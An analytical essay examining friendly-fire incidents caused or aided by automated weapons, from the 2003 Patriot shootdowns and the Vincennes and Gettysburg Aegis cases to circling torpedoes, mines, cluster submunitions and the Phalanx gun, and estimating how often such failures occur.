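Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that an army automates a task because it expects the machine to do it better than people, yet keeps people in place to catch the machine's errors, which requires them to outperform it. They can do so only if they understand the system deeply and have a good picture of what is happening around them. After 1991, Hawley writes, the Army instead cut training and used less experienced crews. In his view, an automated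 weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The F/A-18 shootdown supports this argument well, since the tactical director gave an order without understanding how the system would respond to it. The Tornado shootdown supports it less clearly, because the crew had no air picture and no Mode 1 codes, so even experts would have had little to check. They might have waited a little longer, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

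Alpha Battery's restraint shows that a crew could overrule the system, but skill may not have made the difference, because Alpha was farther from the supposed danger and had more time. The false tracks also suggest that crews did not always accept what was on the screen. If there were hundreds and a battery fired on only one, people must have rejected nearly all of them. Some were probably easy to dismiss, but the same software, unsupervised, might well have fired at more of them.

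In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automated air defence. He says a senior specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. A version appeared only afterwards, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), so outsiders have to take his word for how specific the original was. A forecast of friendly fire also needs the number of errors, and Hawley writes that researchers in his field are very poor at predicting when or how many errors people will make with automation, though they are good at predicting the kinds.

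### Identification, networks and automatic operation

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly fire.

The board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same weakness many times, and the board was puzzled that no one had been determined enough to fix it. The poor IFF performance explains much of the Tornado case but little of the F/A-18 case. Missiles do not carry transponders, so no one would have been suspicious when a supposed missile failed to reply, and a ghost track has no real object behind it that could reply.

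The board also criticised the links between air defence systems. Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships did not reliably share information, and a battery could be "very much alone". The Tornado shootdown fits this criticism, but in the F/A-18 case communication between units made things worse. Echo Battery's crew saw that other batteries and the command post were also tracking the missile, which looked like confirmation from several sources. If interference between the radars had created the false track, the batteries agreed because of the fault, and their agreement was not evidence that the missile was real. A better network would have helped only if it had brought in information from a different kind of source, such as a flight plan or a radar plane.

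The board's remaining criticism was that Patriot was too automatic for this war. Its procedures, displays and software suited a missile attack too heavy for people to keep up with. The crews instead faced nine missiles in a month, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. This criticism explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the other two shortfalls do. The board's full report is secret, but Hawley and colleagues quote its recommendation that Patriot should move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, with training that included confusing situations and surprises.

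Hawley himself accepts that automatic operation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. The right level of human control depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft a commander expects. In 2003 the Army prepared for far more missiles than came.

### Software that users saw too late

Ding, a political scientist, looks for an earlier cause in how the Pentagon buys software. Its contractors usually used the "waterfall" method, in which officials first fix the requirements, then the contractor designs and writes the software, and soldiers try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already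 spent the money.

Ding contrasts this theory with an older one, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in a system with many interacting parts and little slack, small faults will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw, and too quickly for anyone to stop them. Some accidents are therefore unavoidable, however careful the designers are. Patriot is complex and leaves little time to react, and Hawley also calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents.

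The disagreement matters for forecasting. If Perrow is right, better development can make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them, and we should expect them in new systems of similar complexity too. If Ding is right, a weapon that soldiers helped design from the start could have a much better record than Patriot's.

Ding's best evidence concerns the Tornado. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and no one corrected the problem or added it to the crews' training. Because testers had already found the error, it was hardly an unforeseeable combination of faults. But this evidence also supports Hawley's view, because training could have covered the weakness even if the software stayed the same.

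Ding's argument is weaker where it treats poor IFF as a failing of Raytheon's technology. The Defense Science Board's summary describes a general problem with Mode 4 and does not mention Raytheon when discussing it. The fault that mattered most in the Tornado shootdown was in the British jet, and Raytheon could not have repaired it by writing Patriot's software differently.

Ding concedes that the ghost tracks fit the normal accidents theory better, because developers would have struggled to discover them in advance. Riggs's reporting suggests that Ding concedes too much. Soldiers in Kuwait had never seen such ghosts before, which supports Ding's point about development, but they then saw them for weeks before the invasion. One battalion officer wrote daily reports about them, and his commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not make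 the system reproduce the ghosts for practice. By April the ghosts were a known problem without a fix, and Ding's theory would predict such slow communication between users and developers.

For comparison, Ding describes software that the US Air Force used to plan flights in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users, and when the program struggled with the number of flights, they made several repairs within 12 hours. That is impressive, but it was a planning tool in a 17-day operation. It shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs, and says much less about whether the same approach would stop a missile battery from firing at a friend. (Ding's other cases include the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.)

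The three accounts are largely compatible, and two shootdowns with many causes each cannot settle which is right. Faulty identification and poor communications explain most of the Tornado shootdown, and misunderstood automation explains most of the F/A-18 shootdown. Ding's theory helps explain why some of those weaknesses remained when the war began.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, responded most quickly. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so the order more or less removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles needed shooting down, and the Patriots did not fire again in the campaign. The lack of a third shootdown therefore does not show whether the crews or the software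 had improved.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal, it prevents a launch until an operator explicitly consents, which does the job of the standby setting without its drawbacks. An order to get ready should no longer be enough to launch a missile. The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and began to teach crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong.

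The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that aircrews check their IFF with a control authority after every take-off, and that cockpits have a warning for every type of IFF failure. Either measure would probably have alerted the Tornado's crew that their IFF had failed. In 2004 Britain's Ministry of Defence said that it was carrying out the recommendations.

Training changed less than Hawley's team had wanted. The team got good results from a trial course that concentrated on difficult cases and repeated practice with feedback. Units could then buy extra training equipment, but the Army mostly kept its old way of teaching. It also kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they had become experts.

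Tests suggest that the problem survived these changes. Around 2010, the Pentagon's director of testing concluded from a Patriot trial that the system needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews met something they had not trained for. He does not give the number of errors or engagements, so we cannot tell whether the errors had become rarer.

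## What do the two Aegis cruiser shootdowns add?

Patriot's record comes from one weapon in one short war, so the trouble could have been peculiar to Patriot. The US Navy's Aegis system offers a second case. Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It tracks the objects its sensors detect, helps to classify them and pairs them with weapons, and it can run this whole sequence automatically, including firing. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter and nearly hit another. In both incidents, people made the decision to fire.

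### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard. The victims were civilians, so this was not friendly fire, but it is a useful comparison because the crew misidentified the aircraft even though the ship's sensors had collected accurate data.

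In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) identified two main errors. An operator saw a type of military IFF reply that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that reply, and the operator may have picked up another aircraft. He had set his equipment to query the area around the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand.

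The crew also misread the altitude. The airliner was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when the captain gave the order to fire. But 20 to 30 seconds earlier, a crew member had begun reporting that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three colleagues supported him, though it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

One possible reason is that the Aegis display did not show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle. *Machine Failing* quotes an engineer at RCA, the system's manufacturer, who had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s and screamed at his boss about it. Another possibility is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, while the old number passed to an American plane descending to land on a carrier. Anyone who then asked for the altitude under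 the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Nobody has confirmed this, but it illustrates how a system can hold correct data and still mislead its users.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that either error was decisive. In his endorsement of the investigation, he argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He added that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

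The Pentagon promised to modify the displays and test Aegis operators psychologically for combat, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg* was escorting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. American ships there had spent more than a year shooting down drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser directed air defence for the whole carrier group but had hardly worked with it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. The *Gettysburg* operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

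On the night of 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on Yemen. The *Gettysburg* had not taken part in the planning, and members of its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors to raise concerns.

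Several things then went wrong as the jets returned in the early hours of 22 December. The watch was changing over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the coverage of its main radar. The radar plane overhead had a faulty radar. The cruiser's IFF was malfunctioning, and the new watch did not know. Some people on board believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

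Two F/A-18s on their way to the carrier appeared as unknown contacts. The crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the two men in the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The cruiser fired at the second jet about a minute later, but the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it, and nobody died in either incident.

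In the Air Force Times timeline, the first sign of trouble at the group's headquarters came when its legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to cease fire.

The *Gettysburg* launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order could have stopped only the second. The rest of the delay caused no harm, but it could have, because the cruiser had also targeted a third friendly jet. For several minutes, only the judgement of a confused crew kept the ship from firing again.

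### A fault the watch did not know about

A returning Navy jet can show a warship that it is friendly by answering IFF queries or by reporting its position over Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share data. Both methods were unreliable on the *Gettysburg*. Link 16 had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and was down for about three hours earlier that night. The IFF system sometimes showed old data, failed to display Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies to radar tracks.

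Crew members had seen these problems for weeks. But reports of them did not properly reach the chain of command, and the people on watch at the critical moment thought both systems were working. Investigators called this an "expectation and false belief".

An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because a crew stops relying on equipment it knows is dead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the doubtful contacts near a carrier are friendly and a working IFF gets a reply from 99 friends in 100. A contact that does not reply then has about a 1 per cent chance of being a friend. If a fault hides half of the replies, the chance is about 34 per cent. The screen looks the same either way, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will be much too sure that the contact is an enemy.

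### The Navy's verdict

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options, and that he had lost his understanding of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the shootdown.

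They also spread the blame widely. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up forcefully enough, and that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

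The Navy judged the two captains by different standards. Crowe defended the captain of the *Vincennes* on the basis of "what was in his mind at the time", and found that he had no other prudent course. The 2025 investigators asked what the captain of the *Gettysburg* could have known. He might have come out much better under Crowe's standard, since he believed that cruise missiles were approaching his ships. The captain of the *Vincennes* might have done worse under the later one, because his ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing. If researchers rely on official verdicts to identify "human error", their results will therefore depend partly on which standard the investigators used.

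The investigation also led to the discovery of a software fault that kept IFF from working properly with other systems. A Navy official told reporters that the problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships across the fleet. The Navy was still repairing the fault in December 2025. Since the shootdown, it had spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including this one, and had started 15 training initiatives.

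More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting by then. If many of them had the same fault and only one is known to have shot down a friendly jet, the fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. The other ships may have had better-informed crews, or fewer occasions when a friendly jet, a broken display and a Houthi attack coincided.

### Comparison with the Patriot losses

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
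|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew thought it was | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| Source of the wrong label | Software | Software, from a false track | Crew, from an unknown contact |
| IFF | The jet's equipment probably failed without warning | Hardly relevant | The ship's equipment malfunctioned and the watch did not know |
| Contact with other units | One indirect radio link | Other units saw the same false track | Unreliable data link, poorly shared plans |
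| Preparation | Drills on generic threats | Director misjudged what his order would do | Seven days in 45 with the carrier group |
| Who already knew of the weakness | Testers | Soldiers and the manufacturer | Members of the ship's crew |
| How the launch happened | Crew decided to fire | Automatic mode fired after an order to get ready | Captain decided to fire |

In all three cases, someone in the organisation knew about a weakness in identification, but nobody had fixed it or properly explained it to the people who had to account for it when deciding whether to fire.

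The Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases are especially similar. In both, a friendly jet appeared not to answer identification queries because of a fault that the aircrew or the air defenders had not noticed, and the crew that fired took the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. The faulty equipment was in the aircraft in 2003 and in the ship in 2024. Mode 5 had replaced Mode 4 by 2024, but its better codes could not fix the ship's failure to display the replies.

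Patriot's software misidentified aircraft as missiles, whereas the Aegis crew started from contacts marked as unknown and misidentified them itself. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little other information to check. The crew of the *Gettysburg* could have checked with a nearby carrier, other ships and a group headquarters, and investigators thought there was enough time to do so. Nothing fired without an order. A consent control like the one the Army added to Patriot after 2003 would have made no difference on the *Gettysburg*, because the captain consented.

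The 2024 case is therefore more useful than the Patriot cases for understanding how a crew's judgement deteriorates when the software stops supplying information the crew relies on. The Patriot cases are better evidence of how often software misclassifies a friend.

### Did the people fail, or the automation?

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that official blame for the *Vincennes* shootdown fell "not on the machines but on the men". There is a good case for blaming people rather than machines for the *Gettysburg* shootdown too. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to investigators, the watch should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. The legal officer saw friendly symbols at about the time of the shooting. Sailors also knew that the IFF was unreliable, and passing that on at a change of watch requires no technology.

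The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), goes further in this direction. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, too little forceful backup (sailors challenging a mistake) and poor cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its account includes the malfunctioning IFF. The two statements are consistent only if software and electronics do not count as mechanical.

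Such verdicts deserve some suspicion. *Machine Failing* points out that the officers who usually staff military inquiries have reasons not to implicate the senior officials who buy equipment. The official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. The 2025 investigators did describe the equipment faults at length, but someone who read only the summary would classify the case as human error.

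The rival reading is that the automation deteriorated without alerting its users. That is accurate for the watch on duty, who did not know the IFF was down, but less so for the ship as a whole, since other sailors had been complaining about it for weeks. Breaking Defense adds that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. This looks like an unusual kind of automation bias. The crew trusted the system to label any friendly aircraft, so they took a missing label as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly, rather than accepting a wrong label.

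For forecasting, the case should count as a failure of people and automation together. If the IFF had worked, it would very probably have marked both jets as friendly, and the captain's poor grasp of the situation would have hurt nobody. The watch would also have had good reason to call the carrier before shooting if they had known about the fault. Calling the carrier was easier than fixing the IFF and was possible that night, which is presumably why the Navy put most of the blame on people. But the Navy also spent tens of millions of dollars on the software, which suggests that it held a more balanced view than it gave in its press release. A researcher who excludes the case from a list of automation failures because a human gave the order will underestimate how often faulty automation contributes to friendly fire.

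### How many engagements were there?

Unusually, the Red Sea campaign has at least a rough denominator. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the Navy's surface forces, disclosed how many rounds its ships had fired in 15 months. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) reports 220 missiles and 160 shells "over the course of 380 separate engagements". But 220 and 160 add up to 380, so that number is almost certainly the rounds fired, not the engagements. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports that McLane also said ships used about two rounds for each incoming missile, and it puts the number of drones and missiles engaged by ships, aircraft and submarines at more than 400.

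The *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each of two friendly jets. If the Navy's tally includes those two missiles, the possible rates are as follows.

| Denominator | Calculation | Friendly jets fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that ships fired | 2 in 220 | 1 in 110 |
| Targets of those missiles, at two missiles each | 2 in about 110 | 1 in 55 |
| All Houthi drones and missiles engaged | 2 for more than 400 | Fewer than 1 per 200 |

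The middle row is the most comparable to the Patriot figure of 2 friendly jets in 11 engagements. By that measure, the rate fell from 18 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is not good evidence that identification improved, because both campaigns had two mistaken engagements and the Houthis gave the Navy many more real targets than Iraq gave the Patriots. The two mistakes on the *Gettysburg* also came from the same false belief, within about a minute of each other, so they are closer to one event than to two.

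Sources also differ in what they count as an "engagement". Janes reports 770 "total engagements" for the *Dwight D. Eisenhower* carrier group in a nine-month deployment. That is nearly twice the whole Navy's count of drones and missiles engaged over 15 months, because the group's figure includes "non-kinetic" actions, which do not involve firing a weapon. In contrast, Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* credits the destroyer *Carney*, one of the busiest ships, with 51 engagements in its deployment.

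The *Eisenhower* group also launched 155 Standard missiles, the same family as the missile that hit the F/A-18. These were roughly three-quarters of the Standard missiles in McLane's tally, so the campaign's average mostly describes other ships and crews. The American figures also omit at least one other mistaken engagement. Business Insider reports that a German warship fired on an American Reaper drone in February 2024, and that the missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

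A better denominator would be the number of times a friendly aircraft flew within range of a ship expecting an attack. For most of its deployment, the *Gettysburg* was away from the carrier and had few friendly jets to confuse with missiles. It fired on two friendly jets on the first night that the group sent strikes against Yemen and had to bring the jets home under attack. Averaging over the ship's whole deployment, or over every missile the Navy fired, makes the risk that night look much smaller than it was.

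## How often have weapons that engage on their own hit their users?

Torpedoes, mines and automatic guns have all killed people on the side that used them, but only torpedoes have enough data for even a rough rate. At least two of the 14,748 torpedoes that American submarines fired in the Second World War, or about one in 7,400, circled back and sank the submarine that had fired them. For the other weapons, armed forces sometimes counted the victims or the weapons used, but hardly ever both.

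People took part in every Patriot and Aegis launch described so far, even if they only gave a badly understood order. Torpedoes, mines and automatic guns act without a further human decision once someone has released them or switched them on. This makes them the closest precedents for newer autonomous weapons, though most are much simpler. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for a Washington think tank, argues that the damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. Nobody can correct a torpedo until its run is over.

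### Torpedoes that circled back

A submarine could fire a torpedo without pointing straight at its target. After launch, a gyroscope steered the torpedo onto a preset bearing, and it then ran straight. If the steering failed during the turn, the torpedo could keep turning until it came back to its launch point.

The best-documented case is the USS *Tang*, which was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait on the night of 24 October 1944. The Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, describes how the crew withdrew and spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes, inspecting the gyroscopes and confirming that the steering moved freely. They then returned to position and fired the first at a crippled transport, and it ran straight. The second curved sharply to the left as soon as it came out of the tube.

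The captain saw the torpedo's glowing wake, ordered emergency speed and tried to swing the boat out of the way. The torpedo hit near the stern about 20 seconds after firing, and nine men survived.

The torpedo had a safeguard to keep it from exploding beside the tube. The water turned a small propeller that armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. But a torpedo that took 20 seconds to come back had already been armed for eight seconds, so the safeguard did not protect the vessel that fired it.

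The USS *Tullibee* probably sank in the same way off Palau on 26 March 1944. The Navy's report on the *Tang* says only that the evidence indicates this, and just one of the *Tullibee*'s crew survived to describe it. Cox (2017) notes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, a Navy history, that the type of torpedo is unknown.

### How many per torpedo fired

The figure of 14,748 torpedoes comes from the Navy's wartime records. Alden, a retired commander who served on three submarine patrols in the Pacific, checked the underlying list of attacks against the patrol reports and found it accurate. The number of circular runs is much less certain. Amusing Planet's *The Submarine Sunk By Her Own Torpedo* (2019), a popular history article, gives "at least thirty", but it misdates the loss of the *Tullibee* by four months.

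| Event | Count | Per torpedo fired | Per 24 torpedoes (the *Tang*'s full load) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented circular run | At least 30 | At least 1 in 490 | At least 1 in 20 |
| Submarine sunk by its own torpedo | At least 2 | At least 1 in 7,400 | At least 1 in 310 |

A count of two is so small that, because of chance alone, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 61,000 to one in 2,000.

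Both counts are also likely to be too low. In American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence*, a submarine officer who survived a circling torpedo recalls "innumerable stories of unreported incidents" from friends on other boats. Sinkings could also go unrecorded if no one survived to report the cause. If the *Tullibee*'s one survivor had drowned, the Navy would probably have listed the boat as missing, and the known total would be one. The Navy lost 50 other submarines in the war, some without survivors or a known cause. If three of those had sunk themselves, the rate would be about one in 2,900.

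The average also mixes different weapons. Cox describes circling as one of four serious faults of the Mark 14, the standard submarine torpedo when America entered the war, and says the Navy never completely fixed it. Yet no American submarine is known to have sunk because of a circling Mark 14. The torpedo that sank the *Tang* was a Mark 18, a newer electric model. A starting estimate for the Mark 18 would require dividing by the number of Mark 18s fired, which is smaller than 14,748 and would give a higher rate. Alden expected that merging two sets of attack records would eventually let researchers separate the models.

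The Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often went off early, and its contact exploder often failed on a square hit. Each fault hid the next, so the Navy found them one at a time. The faults could also protect the firing submarine. The officer in *Culpable Negligence* believed that a torpedo had circled under his boat and would have destroyed it if its magnetic exploder had not gone off too soon. The Navy ordered crews to disconnect that exploder in June 1943, and the two known sinkings both came afterwards. Two cases are far too few to show that the repair made circling more dangerous. But a weapon can have a good safety record partly because it works badly, and fixing it may make it more dangerous to its users.

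Pre-war tests would not have given a better estimate. Torpedoes were expensive, and Cox reports that the Navy never fired a production model at a real target before the war. It fired torpedoes with practice warheads that were supposed to pass under the target, so it counted one that ran too deep as a success.

Even so, the Navy had good reason to keep firing torpedoes. By Alden's corrected figures, about 1,800 torpedo attacks hit their targets, or roughly 900 for each submarine known to have sunk itself.

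### Torpedoes that homed on sound

Unlike the *Tang*'s torpedo, the acoustic torpedo that German submarines introduced in September 1943 could detect a target. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis of the war at sea, explains that it was guided by a gyroscope, like any other torpedo, until it came close enough to a source of noise, such as a ship's propellers, and then steered towards the noise until it hit something.

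A submarine's propellers also make noise, and the torpedo could not distinguish a German propeller from a British one. To avoid being hit by their own torpedo, German crews dived deep after firing and kept as quiet as they could. This would have helped a great deal, since the American analysts calculated that a torpedo could detect a ship moving at 15 knots from about five times as far away as the same ship moving at 7.

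It is unclear how often the precaution failed. *Analysis of Fratricide in United States Naval Surface and Submarine Forces* (Orloff, 1999), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, attributes two German submarine losses in the Second World War to the boats' own weapons. One was *U-377*, which disappeared with its whole crew in January 1944, so the explanation is an inference. The Allied analysts mostly learned about the acoustic torpedoes that hit something, and neither side could count those that turned towards the wrong ship and missed.

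Orloff also shows how misleading shares of losses can be for these weapons. Own weapons caused about 4 per cent of American submarine losses in the Second World War (2 of 52) and 4 per cent of German ones in the First (8 of 178), but only 0.3 per cent of German ones in the Second (2 of 784). The last figure is low partly because the Allies sank so many German submarines that almost any other cause would look rare. The types of boat also differed. Seven of the eight German boats lost this way in the First World War were minelayers that hit mines they had laid themselves.

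### Mines

A mine's users need to know where it is to avoid it. Orloff lists two American ships that sank on American mines in 1942, the destroyer *Tucker* and the troopship *President Coolidge*. Both steamed into a new defensive minefield at Espiritu Santo, in the South Pacific, because nobody had given their captains adequate directions around it. The mines worked as designed, and the failure was in communication, as it was in many cases where a person fired the weapon.

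The records on land mines in Korea and Vietnam are too poor to calculate a rate. American units in Korea laid many mines without recording the positions and abandoned others when they retreated in 1950. In Vietnam, the enemy dug up American mines and turned American duds into booby traps. Casualty records often show that a mine wounded someone but not who made or laid it. American explosives certainly hit many of the victims, but an enemy soldier who lays a captured mine makes a new decision to attack, so his victims are not friendly fire casualties.

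The 1991 Gulf War looks more promising as a source of data, because the United States counted the mines it used. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) puts the number at 117,634. All were "smart" mines, designed to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to the Pentagon, 99.99 per cent do so, which would have left about 12 live mines from the whole war, and their batteries should have run down within 120 days.

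GAO found that landmines killed or injured 81 Americans, out of 1,364 casualties from all causes. The military services attributed none of the 81 to American mines, but for 142 casualties they could not identify the type of mine or unexploded munition responsible. The rate for the almost 118,000 American mines therefore lies between zero and one casualty for every 830 mines, which would be the rate if American mines had caused all 142. The records don't allow a narrower range, but the true rate is surely much closer to zero, since Iraq had laid its own mines and many of the 142 were probably victims of other munitions.

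The Department of Defense objected that GAO's report was speculative and inaccurate. GAO replied that nearly all the data had come from the services and that the department had offered no better figures. They mainly disputed the report of a contractor who had cleared part of the battlefield in Kuwait and counted a very large number of American duds, both mines and cluster munitions. If many of those were mines, the 99.99 per cent figure was too optimistic.

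The low toll is poor evidence of what the mines would have done among friendly troops, and a firm count of zero would be too. The toll was low partly because American commanders were reluctant to use mines on ground their own troops might have to cross. Aircraft dropped 116,770 of the mines, many of them to catch Iraqi missile launchers in places where no American was likely to walk. Marine artillery fired only 864, fewer than one in a hundred, to strengthen a defensive position.

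### Submunitions that became mines

Bomblets from rockets and artillery shells killed many more Americans in that war than American mines are known to have killed. A rocket or shell scatters these submunitions over an area, and they are meant to explode on landing, without selecting a target. One that fails to explode may go off later when somebody disturbs it, so it becomes, in effect, an unintended mine.

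GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) found that American submunitions killed at least 25 US military personnel. The Army blamed 16 of the deaths on people mishandling unexploded submunitions. In one medical company from Connecticut, at least 11 soldiers collected these duds as souvenirs, despite repeated warnings not to touch anything on the battlefield. An officer told others in the unit that the duds were harmless. Some later exploded, killing two people and injuring seven.

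Those soldiers were careless, but their weapon also failed far more often than the Army wanted. In acceptance tests, 2 to 23 per cent of the submunitions from the Army's main rocket launcher were duds, against a goal of 5 per cent. The highest rate came from rockets chilled to −25°F, far colder than Kuwait. A full load of 12 rockets carried 7,728 submunitions, so it could leave between 154 and 1,777 duds. At the highest rate, 67 such loads would have left more duds than the total number of mines the United States used in the war.

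About half the duds that testers examined had failed because of the arming screw. A ribbon fluttering behind each submunition was supposed to work the screw loose, but the rocket's spin turned the submunition in the direction that tightened the screw. If the ribbon did not shake it loose in the first second or so, the submunition landed unarmed. Another fifth of the duds had hit the ground at too shallow an angle. The whole stock shared the design, so a commander could not avoid the problem by firing more rockets or choosing a different launcher.

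The Army had known since the mid-1980s that half its production lots missed the goal, but did not investigate until December 1989. It had bought the rockets for a defensive war against the Soviet Union in Europe, in which American troops were not expected to advance over ground they had just bombarded. In 1991 they did advance over such ground, so the number of friendly troops exposed to duds rose from almost none to many thousands, although the dud rate was the same as before.

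According to Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, US Central Command cut back its use of air-dropped cluster bombs once the ground offensive began, for fear of hitting its own side. GAO reports that some units stopped moving because they feared what lay ahead.

We can't calculate a rate from this evidence because the Army did not record how many rounds of each type it fired or how many submunitions failed. A count of rounds alone would not have been enough, because a soldier's risk depended more directly on how much contaminated ground he crossed and whether he picked up unexploded munitions.

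### Phalanx

Phalanx, the warship gun with an automatic mode, is much closer to a modern autonomous weapon. It identifies on its own which fast-approaching objects are threats, and it tracks its shells to correct its aim. People discussing its dangers regularly cite three incidents, but the gun's role differed in each.

In October 1989 the USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired again at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea. Some of the shells from this second burst struck the bridge of another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer. Nobody is known to have ordered the second burst, which suggests that the gun was operating automatically. It fired at a legitimate target without checking what lay behind it, and had not misidentified the *Iwo Jima*.

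In February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* was shelling the coast of Kuwait when Iraq fired two anti-ship missiles. The *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that give a false radar echo to draw missiles away. A Phalanx gun on the frigate *Jarrett*, two or three miles away, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four shells hit the *Missouri*, but no one was seriously hurt. The *Jarrett*'s crew had chosen the mode, but no person chose that target. Both ships' defences worked roughly as designed, since the chaff was meant to look like a target and the Phalanx was meant to fire without human approval.

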